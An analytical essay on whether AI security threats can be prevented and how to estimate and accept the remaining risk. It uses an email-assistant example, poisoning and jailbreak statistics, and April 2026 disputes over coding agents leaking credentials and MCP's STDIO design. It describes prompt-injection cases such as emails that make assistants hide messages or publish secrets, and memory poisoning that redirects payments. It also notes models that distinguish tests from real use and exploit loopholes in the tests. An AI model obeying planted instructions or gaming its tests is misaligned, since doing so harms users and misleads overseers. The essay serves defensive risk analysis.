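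The study is strong evidence against trusting a defence that has been tested only against fixed attacks. It is weaker evidence that prevention is impossible, because all 12 defences, as far as their designs are public, rely on a trained model to react correctly to hostile text. Other defences don't, such as a mail server that blocks unknown addresses or the parts of CaMeL that enforce its policies.

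Image recognition has a longer record of broken defences, but there too, training a model against attacks optimised afresh during the training did produce meaningful robustness, at least to the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's find-and-retrain cycle applies a similar idea to agents, and the attack success rates that developers publish have fallen a good deal since the study came out. Nasr and colleagues don't claim that prevention is impossible. They say that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust; similarly, breaking 12 defences doesn't prove that a thirteenth will break.

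### How much poison an attacker needs

For data poisoning, the main question is how much material an attacker has to plant. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a small and roughly constant number of poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of quite different sizes, although the larger models had trained on far more text. The attacker in these experiments therefore didn't need to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would have meant planting 20 times as many documents in a set 20 times larger.

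The backdoor was simple and made the model write gibberish when a trigger appeared. More complicated behaviour might need more documents, and the experiments didn't include models as large as the leading commercial ones. The study also doesn't rule out finding the documents or undoing their effect. It does undermine the idea that a training set is safe because it is huge, so developers have to rely on checking their sources and testing the finished model, both of which cost money but are possible in principle.

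### Sorting the threats

The table sorts the threats listed at the start by the strongest reason for calling each one unpreventable. It lists backdoors from a dishonest trainer separately from poisoning by outsiders, because the 2022 proof covers only backdoors planted by the trainer.

| Threat | Best ground at present | Result that would change the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from a dishonest trainer | Proven limit, on detection only | A way to remove backdoors from language models without finding them, or to verify cheaply that the trainer followed the agreed procedure |
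| Jailbreaks | Proven limit for some filters and for suppressed behaviour; otherwise a limit of present designs | Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability altogether, or a defence inside the model that survives adaptive attackers |
| Prompt injection | Limit of present designs | A model with enforced separation that survives adaptive attackers and still completes ordinary tasks |
| Adversarial examples | Limit of present designs | A guarantee that covers realistic changes to any input, with little loss of accuracy |
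| Alteration of open weights | Limit of present designs, though nobody can recall the copies | Weights that stay safe after a well-funded team has tried to retrain them |
| Data poisoning by outsiders | Cost of checking the data | A cheap and reliable check; or, in the other direction, a proof that outsiders can plant poison that no check will find |
| Model extraction | Cost, to the attacker and in lost service to customers | A proof that any useful service gives away enough to build a close copy, which would make it a proven limit |
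| Theft of weights by states | Cost of security | A working data centre that keeps out a full-time team with a state's resources |

Few limits on prevention have been proven, and those apply to particular defences and under certain conditions. The result on backdoors would no longer hold if someone broke the cryptography it relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues also raised the possibility in 2022 of verifying the training, but the trainer would have to do considerably more work than for ordinary training. Verification also suits a customer who is buying only computing power better than one who depends on the trainer's expertise.

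Whether jailbreaks are impossible to prevent or just not yet prevented depends on the harm. If a developer wants the model never to be rude, Wolf and colleagues' theorem comes close to showing that prevention is impossible, because nobody is likely to remove all rudeness from a model trained on human writing. If the harm is instructions for making a particular weapon, a developer might remove enough of the knowledge that the theorem's condition no longer holds.

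Prompt injection could still be proven impossible to prevent, or researchers could find a design that prevents it. A proof of impossibility would have to cover the model and the tools and controls around it, and show how much usefulness any safe design must give up. To show that a design prevents prompt injection, researchers would have to let skilled people who know the design attack it for as long as they like, and report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. The owner of the email assistant should therefore record the risk as one that current models can't remove, and name success in such a test as a reason to reopen the decision.

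## Can the residual risk be estimated well enough to accept it?

An owner who records that current models can't remove a risk still has to estimate its size, so that the organisation can tell whether it falls within its tolerance. For prompt injection, the estimate usually starts from a published attack success rate, but the owner needs to know how likely a leak is over a year and what it would cost.

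### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that all of them fail. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is about 63% over 100 attempts, as with the email filter earlier, and 99% over 500.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose a published average of 1% comes from 100 scenarios, one where the attack always works and 99 where it never does. An attacker stuck with a scenario picked at random still has only a 1% chance of success after 500 attempts, while the formula gives 99%.

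Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle this for jailbreaks by letting the chance of success vary between harmful requests. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of requests that an attacker breaks within $N$ attempts is then about

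$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests almost never succeed, so the total climbs slowly. The table compares the two assumptions for $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, values from one of their simulations.

| Attempts per request | Every request has the same chance | The chance varies between requests |
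|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 89% |

With 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that a test with a single attempt can misidentify the more effective attack. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple changes to the text of a request had a lower success rate than a rival attack after one attempt, but a higher one by the fifteenth. The method is fitted only to the requests in the test, so its predictions may fail for other requests.

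Even the number of successful attacks depends on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that unchanged requests, sent several times, had a success rate of 100% when the answers were checked only for phrases of refusal, 50% when another language model graded them, and 42% when people reviewed them informally. The email assistant is easier to score, because we only need to check whether the price list left the company.

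### Attackers who reuse what works

Attackers tend to reuse a method once it works, which matters when interpreting the success rates that OpenClaw quotes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest behind those rates, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. Most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the assistant's answer also hid it from the user. An owner who relies on employees to notice leaks would probably undercount attacks like these.

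The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of their 271,588 attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 they submitted for judging after seeing how the model responded. Neither figure applies to a thief who already has a working email, because the organisers removed exact duplicates, while a thief would send the same email to every company that uses the product. Some strategies also worked across 21 of the scenarios and on several families of models.

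Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. They don't claim to measure how often attacks happen in practice. A few skilled people probably influenced the results strongly, so the average may describe neither a novice nor an expert.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates misuse attempts before and after someone releases a universal jailbreak that others can reuse. Before the release, attempts advance at the pace the safeguards allow. Afterwards, those under way keep their progress, and all attempts advance as if the model had no safeguards. Suppose people make 500 attempts a year, of which 0.1% succeed with safeguards and 20% without. With safeguards working all year, the developer should expect one success every two years. If a universal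 jailbreak circulates for 30 days before the developer blocks it, about 41 attempts fall in that period and about eight succeed. The estimate then depends far more on how long the jailbreak circulates than on the success rate with safeguards.

Attacks also come in bursts. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) use a process in which each attack temporarily makes another more likely. In their illustration, each attack sets off 0.6 more on average, which raises a background rate of 27 attacks per period to a long-run average of 67.5. They cite research in which this kind of process fitted recorded data breaches better than one in which past attacks have no effect on later ones. An owner who spreads a yearly average evenly over twelve months will underestimate the number of attacks in the month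 after someone publishes a new technique.

The number of attempts depends on the prize as well. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, let the attacker choose it. If a breach is worth $G$, each attempt costs $c$ and a single attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the attacker picks the number of attempts $y$ that maximises

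$$G\left[1-(1-s)^y\right]-cy$$

and doesn't attack at all if $s$ is below $1-e^{-c/G}$. With emails that cost £10 each, that threshold is about 1% for the thief who values the price list at £1,000, as before, and 0.02% for the rival who values it at £50,000.

The earlier estimate of one leak in ten years assumed 50 hostile emails a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success. At that success rate, the thief would not attack. The rival would do best to send about 1,150 emails, at a cost of £11,500, for a 90% chance of getting the list. If the developer halved the success rate, the rival would send about 1,600 and still have an 80% chance. This calculation still assumes that attempts are independent, and also that nobody at the company notices over a thousand hostile emails. Even so, it shows that an owner can't assume the number of attacks will stay the same when the defences, or the value of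 what they protect, change.

### How much prevention is worth buying

Some risk will remain whatever the company spends, so the owner needs a way to decide when to stop. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave the standard economic answer. Let $v$ be the chance that an attack would succeed without further spending, and $L$ the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. Spending $z$ lowers the chance of success to $S(z,v)$. The company should choose $z$ to maximise

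$$[v-S(z,v)]L-z$$

which is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent.

Take $v=0.5$, $L=\$2$ million and $S=v/(1+z/100{,}000)$. With no spending, the expected loss is \$1 million. The company should keep spending until the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss:

$$\frac{10}{(1+z/100{,}000)^2}=1$$

The bracket must therefore equal the square root of 10, about 3.16, which makes the best spending about \$216,000. An attack would still succeed 15.8% of the time, leaving an expected loss of about \$316,000. Spending \$900,000 would reduce the expected loss to \$100,000, but the spending and the loss would total \$1 million, no better than doing nothing. So accepting some risk can be rational even when the company could reduce it further.

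Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%, of the original expected loss for two families of function: $v/(\alpha z+1)^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ at least 1, and $v^{\alpha z+1}$. In the example, the best spending is 21.6% of that loss. Ebel and Mitra credit Baryshnikov and Lelarge with later extending the result to every log-convex function, which is roughly one where each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

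The limit fails for other functions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers a threat that a company can remove completely by spending a fixed sum $b$:

$$S=v\left(1-\frac{z}{b}\right)^k$$

As spending approaches $b$, each dollar removes a growing share of what is left. The optimal spending can then approach 50% of the expected loss, and with a small change to the function, this result holds under the original assumptions. If the second derivative no longer has to be continuous, the optimal spending can approach 100%. A manager who treats 37% as a general ceiling on security budgets is therefore relying on a curve whose shape nobody has measured. Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of the original families describes a real system.

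Retraining a model against prompt injection probably gives diminishing returns, as in the original families. Blocking the assistant from sending email is closer to Willemson's case, because it removes one consequence altogether at a known price. The original model also leaves out damage limitation, since spending in it lowers only the chance of a breach, not the resulting loss. When a threat is hard to prevent, limiting the damage by keeping sensitive files out of the assistant's reach may be a better use of money.

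### Losses that others bear, or that nobody can absorb

Suppose the leaked files contain suppliers' bank details, and fraudsters use them to steal from the suppliers. The company will count only the part of the loss it bears itself. The next table repeats the \$2 million example with the company bearing different shares of the loss.

| Share of the loss that the company bears | Its best spending | Expected loss to everyone |
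|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | \$216,000 | \$316,000 |
| 50% | \$124,000 | \$447,000 |
| 25% | \$58,000 | \$632,000 |
| 10% | \$0 | \$1,000,000 |

At 10%, the company spends nothing, which is correct by its own accounts. The Council of Economic Advisers warned the US government in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that companies acting rationally can invest too little in security when costs fall on outsiders. An acceptance signed by the head of operations is therefore weak evidence that the risk is acceptable to the people whose data the assistant can read. Contracts, liability and regulation can move some of the loss back to the company.

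The calculation also doesn't work for catastrophic losses, which Gordon and Loeb exclude. They assume that a company considers only its average loss, so a certain loss of £20,000 is as bad as a 10% chance of losing £200,000. The refuge shouldn't treat the two as equally bad, and neither should a company that the larger loss would bankrupt.

Estimates also tend to be weakest where the possible loss is greatest. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In 2025, several developers' tests couldn't rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, so the developers added safeguards without an estimate of how likely that harm was.

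### Standards for an acceptable risk

Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and impact bands along the other. Each cell has a colour, and green usually means acceptable. Risks in the same cell can differ greatly. Suppose one band runs from 1% to 10% a year and another from £100,000 to £1 million. A 9% chance of losing £900,000 has an expected cost of £81,000 and shares a cell with a 1.1% chance of losing £110,000, which has an expected cost of £1,210. An 11% chance of losing £110,000 falls in a higher likelihood band than the 9% chance of losing £900,000, although its expected cost is only £12,100.

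A matrix also turns an uncertain estimate into a definite colour. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed scores make the risks of AI systems look misleadingly stable, because the systems' behaviour changes with retraining and new data. Its alternative, based on over 1,200 recorded incidents, still starts with likelihood and impact, but adjusts for factors such as how exposed the system is, then runs simulations to show a range of outcomes. The range is useful, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the systems that ran without trouble.

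British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call the result ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a Court of Appeal decision in 1949, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The regulator also treats some risks as intolerable regardless of cost. If a cost became grossly disproportionate at three times the expected loss it removed, the company in the \$2 million example would have to spend about \$448,000, roughly twice the economic optimum, and about \$183,000 of expected loss would remain.

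No safety law applies this standard to a leaked price list, but the owner could still use it. It requires less information than a full risk estimate, because the owner only has to compare the cost of the next precaution with the risk it removes. Disconnecting the payroll from the email assistant costs almost nothing, so the company should do it even if nobody knows whether to expect a leak once in five years or once in fifty.

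Article 9 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as that is technically feasible, then control what they can't eliminate and inform the organisations that use the system. They must judge the residual risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall, and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The article gives no number for "acceptable". It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it probably doesn't apply to an assistant that only answers invoice queries.

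These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. The Act allowed the European Commission to fine them from 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers a way to comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter defines tiers of risk in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The decision therefore rests mostly on capabilities,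 which testers can at least try to measure, rather than on a probability that nobody can calculate. The developer still chooses the tiers and the margin, so a company more willing to take risks can set them to allow more risk.

### Whether insurers will price it

Insurers are a useful check on these judgements because they lose money when their estimates are too low. They need to know roughly how often customers will claim and for how much, and they need most customers not to claim at the same time. Prompt injection is a poor fit for the last condition because a thousand companies may run assistants on the same model, and one reusable attack could work against all of them in the same week.

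Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion that removes cover for almost any use of AI from several kinds of professional and management liability policies. Others have started selling cover for AI. Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses caused by AI products that perform worse than expected, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining audits of AI agents with insurance.

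An insurer may exclude a risk from a general policy only to charge for it separately, so an exclusion doesn't prove that nobody can price the risk. An insurer can also sell cover without knowing the probability of a loss, by charging a high premium and capping what it pays. Cover that pays out only if performance falls may leave out the risk that the owner accepted. If an assistant lets through 0.2% of attacks both in testing and in use, it has performed as expected, and the company may have to pay for a leak itself.

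The owner should therefore ask an insurer for a quote that names prompt injection and covers a leak through an authorised tool. If the insurer refuses, the owner has reason to doubt a confident internal estimate. An offer with a limit of £50,000 would cover at most a quarter of the £200,000 loss.

### Estimates that the email assistant's owner could defend

The owner can justify an upper limit on the loss more easily than an estimate of its probability. Engineers can list every file the assistant can open and every action it can take, and managers can put a price on the worst combination. That figure remains valid even if an attacker's first email succeeds, provided that software outside the model restricts the assistant to those files and actions. The figure becomes unreliable when the files include other people's secrets, because the company can't judge their value.

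Comparisons between products in the same test are fairly safe too, even though the rates don't predict what will happen at the company. Any exact annual probability of a leak depends on a forecast of how many skilled attackers will appear next year, which the owner can't defend.

A break-even calculation avoids some of this difficulty. The assistant saves £60,000 a year and a leak costs £200,000, so it pays for itself as long as leaks happen less than 0.3 times a year, or about three times a decade. On the earlier assumptions, ordinary attacks cause 0.1 leaks a year, which leaves 0.2 for determined rivals. If such a rival has a 90% chance of success, the assistant still pays for itself as long as one appears less than about once every four and a half years. The owner can ask people who know the industry whether that is plausible, which is much easier to judge than the exact chance of a leak.

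The company can also limit the number of attempts, which is one of the uncertain numbers. Suppose software pauses the assistant after every 20 messages from unknown senders until an employee has checked them. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the rival's chance falls to about 4% per batch. This helps only against someone who still has to experiment on the company itself. A rival who has practised on a copy of the product may need only one email, so the owner should accept the risk only if the company could also bear the full £200,000 loss.

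## What happens to threats after they are accepted or excluded

An owner who accepts the risk of a leak relies on guesses about who will attack, who will pay for the damage and whether the company's controls will hold. A supplier that excludes a class of attack relies on similar guesses. Any of these guesses can prove wrong, but people tend to stop looking at a threat once they have decided what to do about it.

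### Whether exclusions match what attackers do

Surveys of practitioners suggest that many companies left threats to AI unaddressed without ever deciding to accept them. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, reports that 25 of the 28 organisations interviewed lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Data poisoning worried them most. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, surveyed 139 practitioners and reports that organisations had more defences if they had met threats before or expected to become a target. Basing defences on experience and expected threats is sensible when the budget is limited, but a company that cannot detect attacks will believe it faces none and continue to spend nothing on defending against them.

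*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, compared the attacks that researchers study with the ways companies use AI. Every kind of attack was possible in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that outsiders rarely get. All three studies mostly concern older kinds of machine learning, so they don't show how many companies have considered instructions planted in email.

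Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues had already criticized this mismatch in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). Researchers often build attacks using gradients, which are calculated from a model's internals and show which small change to an input will fool it. Apruzzese's team examined real phishing pages that had got past an automated detector and found much cruder tricks, such as blurring or cropping the imitated company's logo. They wanted threat models to include an attack's cost to the attacker, who will usually pick the cheapest method that works.

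This argument supports leaving some exotic attacks out of a threat model, but not prompt injection. Prompt injection can take no more effort than writing an email, and people did better than automated search at attacking the defences Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025. An exclusion based on the effort an attack requires also needs a date, because a free program may be able to carry out next year an attack that takes a specialist a month today.

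### Vendor policies compared with reported incidents

Piao and colleagues compared AI vendors' disclosure policies with about 320 incidents up to December 2024 that involved vendors in their sample. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of them, and misinformation for 15%. Only about 5% of vendors accepted vulnerability reports about these problems. Several large vendors focused much more on model theft and adversarial examples, each of which made up less than 10% of the incidents.

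Academic researchers had much the same priorities as the vendors. Over half of the AI papers that Piao and colleagues counted at four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 were about adversarial examples, poisoning or model extraction.

Vendors could also be slow to respond to research. The first academic attack of the model extraction kind appeared in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. They reacted faster to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which people discussed widely on social media after ChatGPT came out. (Piao and colleagues date the first policy on prompt injection, by the software company Asana, to 2020. The term didn't exist until 2022, so the date is probably a mistake.)

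The comparison doesn't prove that vendors guard against the wrong things, because the database depends heavily on journalists and members of the public. A chatbot's false claim about a politician is easy to spot and likely to make the news, whereas a company whose price list leaks may fix the flaw quietly or never notice the leak. The count also gives an offensive sentence the same weight as the theft of a company's data.

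Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track harmful or false content, through separate reporting channels and monitoring of use, and share the data with outside researchers. They don't ask vendors to pay for reports of such content. Tracking would help with any excluded threat, since a vendor that doesn't track a problem can't tell when its reason for excluding that problem has stopped being true.

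It is harder to find out how often people attack AI agents for gain. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, its guidance on a protocol that connects tools to AI agents. The guidance lists risks that have been "identified and/or exploited in the real world", so some may never have been used in an attack. In one case, researchers showed that a malicious tool could make an assistant expose a user's WhatsApp messages. Other cases involve flaws that let attackers run their own code, but the agency doesn't name anyone who suffered a loss from them.

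In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) worried that, as late as December 2025, there had been no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm. The lack of such a case is some evidence that criminals had easier ways to make money. It is weaker evidence that injections were failing, because a successful one can leave very little trace. The assistant uses its own account and permissions, so the theft looks like ordinary work unless somebody reads the logs looking for it.

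### Planning for memory poisoning before attackers use it

Some assistants keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false note. For example, an attacker's email might lead a company's assistant to record that a supplier has changed its bank account. When an employee asks weeks later where to send a payment, the assistant gives the attacker's account number, and by then nobody connects the answer with the email.

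The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could gain lasting remote control of a user's ChatGPT in this way. According to *AI Domination*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he reported the problem to OpenAI in early October 2024 and recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before storing a memory. Attackers don't seem to have used the technique widely since. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that researchers still carry out most of the demonstrations, which gives organisations time to prepare. His industry sells protection, so his statement that the threat has mostly not arrived is more credible than a warning would be.

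A company that bought an expensive defence in 2024 would have paid for two years of protection it probably didn't need, so a security team may be right to deal with more urgent problems first. However, some measures work only if the company takes them before the attack. For example, Kasabji recommends that every memory be labelled with when the assistant made it and where the information came from. If the company doesn't record this at the time, it can't later identify the memories that came from a hostile email, and may have to delete every memory.

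Rob O'Connor of the technology company Insight warns in the same article that the effects of a poisoned memory may not appear for weeks or months. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't trace a payment made in July to an email that arrived in April. Adding labels and keeping logs for longer are cheap, and they also help with ordinary mistakes. The company should start with these measures, or switch the memory off if nobody uses it, and buy specialised scanning tools only when there are signs of real attacks.

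### Coding agents that leaked their projects' credentials

Two disputes in April 2026 concerned what happens to a product's users after its maker treats an attack as a limit of the design. The first involved GitHub, which hosts software projects and can run an automated job whenever an outsider proposes a change or reports a problem. Some projects use AI agents in these jobs. The agent then reads the outsider's text in an environment that also holds credentials for the project and other services.

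The security researcher Aonan Guan, helped by two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, found that planted text could make three of these agents publish the credentials. For two of them, the outsider's text was enough. For the third, GitHub's Copilot Agent, somebody on the project also had to assign the outsider's report to the agent, but that person couldn't see the instruction hidden in it. The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

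| Agent | Reward | The vendor's response | Guan's objection |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one command | The agent still has far more tools than a review needs |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the prompt | The agent's tools haven't changed |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | $500 | Called the flaw a known limitation of the architecture | Untrusted text, powerful tools and secrets are still in one place |

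The vendors had reasons for doing so little. Anthropic said its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", according to Guan's account, which is reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). Anthropic added security advice to the documentation so that users could decide where to run the tool. GitHub at first closed Guan's report as a known issue that posed no significant risk and that its staff couldn't reproduce, but later said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure further. By default, GitHub also withholds a project's secrets from jobs triggered by changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of the project, so some of the vulnerable projects must have relaxed that setting.

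Anthropic's explanation is hard to reconcile with its own rating of the flaw's severity, which was 9.4 out of 10. A tool that reviews other people's changes for security problems will encounter hostile text. If it can't read such text safely, users need to know before they install it, and a later addition to the documentation won't reach most existing users. GitHub reopened Guan's report after he showed that the company had built filters to prevent this kind of exposure, which suggests that its engineers once thought the risk worth some effort.

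None of the three vendors published a security advisory or obtained a CVE, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Many projects fix the version of each tool they use so that updates don't break anything, and they rely on scanners that look for CVEs to detect dangerous versions. These scanners can't flag a vulnerability that has no CVE, so a project could have kept running the old version of Anthropic's tool months after Anthropic had blocked the command that Guan used.

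The vendors could argue that a CVE normally tells users which version is safe, and no version of these agents is safe from prompt injection. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) offers a way round this, which is to treat an unpatchable AI attack as a class and give each specific case its own entry. Ordinary security already has separate public catalogues for classes of weakness and particular flaws. Under this scheme, prompt injection would remain open as a class, while the route by which Claude Code Security Review leaked credentials would have an identifier, a list of affected versions and a version in which Anthropic blocked it.

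Sinha and colleagues compare this with Spectre, a class of flaw in modern processors that nobody can fully repair. Manufacturers still patch the known ways to exploit it and add safeguards that make new exploits harder. The comparison suits the GitHub agents, because engineers can close the routes by which secrets leave. Sinha and colleagues also expect such flaws to need longer disclosure periods and coordination among more parties. That seems right here, since Guan's method worked on three companies' products and he thinks it would probably work on agents that handle email or workplace chat.

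Publishing an entry for every successful prompt would be useless, for the reasons vendors give when they reject jailbreak reports, but publishing one for each distinct attack route would produce far fewer entries. OpenClaw's agent had two comparable flaws that spring, which let a prompt-injected model change protected settings, and both are in public databases. Three of the largest AI vendors can do the same if a free project can.

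### The MCP design that Anthropic called expected

The second dispute concerned STDIO, one way of connecting a tool to an AI application under the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The application starts the tool as a program on its own computer, using a command from its settings. An outsider who can change those settings can choose which program runs. The security company OX Security contacted Anthropic, which created the protocol, in January 2026 and published its findings in April. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this design a critical vulnerability at the core of the protocol.

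OX Security counts over 150 million downloads of affected software, more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. These figures give an idea of how widely people use the protocol, but they don't show how many systems are exposed, because not every download is running and a server that uses STDIO is exposed only if somebody untrusted can influence its settings. OX Security's demonstrations are better evidence of exposure, since it ran commands on six live platforms belonging to other companies. It also reported flaws in ten products built on the protocol, three of which had a patch when it published.

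Anthropic declined to change the design. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post about the findings, quotes Anthropic's reply that the design is "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a secure default. Anthropic considers developers who build applications on the protocol responsible for checking the input. LangChain, whose software many developers use to build such applications, gave a similar answer about its own users.

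The MCP project's security policy gives the reasons for this position. The application and the tool run on the same computer and may have the same privileges. A malicious tool can already run any code because the user has started it, and a malicious application already controls the tool it started. The project therefore doesn't promise to protect either from the other. The policy states that STDIO "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who wants isolation must provide it. Flaws that outsiders can reach through the protocol's remote connections remain in scope.

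This boundary is coherent. A feature meant to start a program has to run the command it receives, and developers who let strangers write that command through a web application have made a serious mistake of their own. OX Security replies that so many developers made this mistake that the design must be partly at fault. It argues that one change to the official software would have protected everyone who builds on it. Instead, OX Security had to make over 30 separate disclosures to get individual projects fixed.

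OX Security's proposals went well beyond filtering the input. According to the journalist Kevin Townsend, they included a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to switch on before their software could run arbitrary commands. This seems better than either side's main position, because it would keep the feature for those who need it and make them notice the decision. It wouldn't have protected developers who switched the mode on without thinking. But parameterised queries also depend on developers using them, and SQL injection still became rarer once using them was the easy option.

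The National Security Agency's guidance, published a month later, partly supports both sides. Like Anthropic, the agency tells developers that secure behaviour has to come from careful implementation. But it also asks for clearer specifications and warns that engineers can't treat MCP's risks as isolated problems to patch one at a time. It describes developers who set up MCP servers quickly without fully understanding what they expose, so "the developer will check the input" is a doubtful assumption for a threat model.

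It is also unclear who could now make the change. Tom's Hardware reports that in December 2025 Anthropic had donated MCP to a foundation run by the Linux Foundation, a month before OX Security wrote to Anthropic. Anthropic still answered for the design, and critics still treated it as the owner. When an organisation hands over a product, the new owner should also receive the list of risks the old owner accepted, or nobody will be responsible for reconsidering them.

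### Who is left with the risk

Suppliers' exclusions can combine so that each supplier leaves the same threat to somebody else. HashiCorp makes Vault, which stores passwords and keys, and offers a connection that lets AI agents use it. *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes the underlying AI model and its inherent vulnerabilities. This is fair, because HashiCorp can't repair other companies' models. The developers of those models say that they can't fully stop prompt injection, and the MCP project leaves isolation to whoever deploys the software. A company that connects an agent to Vault therefore has no promise from any of the three suppliers about what happens when an attacker uses a planted instruction to request a password.

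That company can read the three documents before it buys. It should look for any threat that all three exclude, and either handle that threat itself or leave the products unconnected. Others who could be harmed don't have this choice. If a thief uses a software project's stolen credentials to alter its code, everyone who installs the next version may suffer. Suppliers may also suffer if the email assistant leaks their bank details. A company has less reason to prevent losses that fall on others, so whoever accepts such a risk should have to record who those others are and what the company will do for them.

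### Normalisation of deviance

In January 1986, a seal failure in a booster rocket caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied the decisions that led to the launch. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in a way that the design didn't allow for. Each time, engineers examined the damage, found reasons to consider it tolerable and approved the next flight. Every safe return made the next approval easier, until engineers came to expect a fault that would once have stopped a launch. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the people involved weren't knowingly breaking rules, which made it hard for them to see what was happening.

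Rehberger applies the idea to AI in the essay that Willison discusses. Companies let a model act on its own even though they know that its output is unreliable and that outsiders can influence it. When nothing bad happens, they take the lack of a successful attack as proof that the system is secure, and give the model more to do.

Most of the differences between the two cases leave AI users worse off. NASA's engineers recovered the boosters after each flight and could see the damage to the seals, but a company may see no sign of a successful injection. Nobody chose when the seals would fail, whereas an attacker can wait until the whole company depends on an assistant.

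Even without these complications, a year with no known leaks is weak evidence that leaks are rare. Suppose the owner of the email assistant doesn't know whether leaks happen once in ten years on average, which would make the assistant well worth having, or once in two years, which would make it cost more than it saves. If leaks arrive at random, the chance of a year without one is 90% at the lower rate and still 61% at the higher rate. If the company would notice only half of its leaks, the chance of a year with no noticed leaks is 78% even at the higher rate. Three years in a row without a leak are stronger evidence, since the chance of that is 74% at the lower rate and 22% at the higher rate. By then, however, the supplier has probably replaced the model several times, so the early years are evidence about a version no longer in use.

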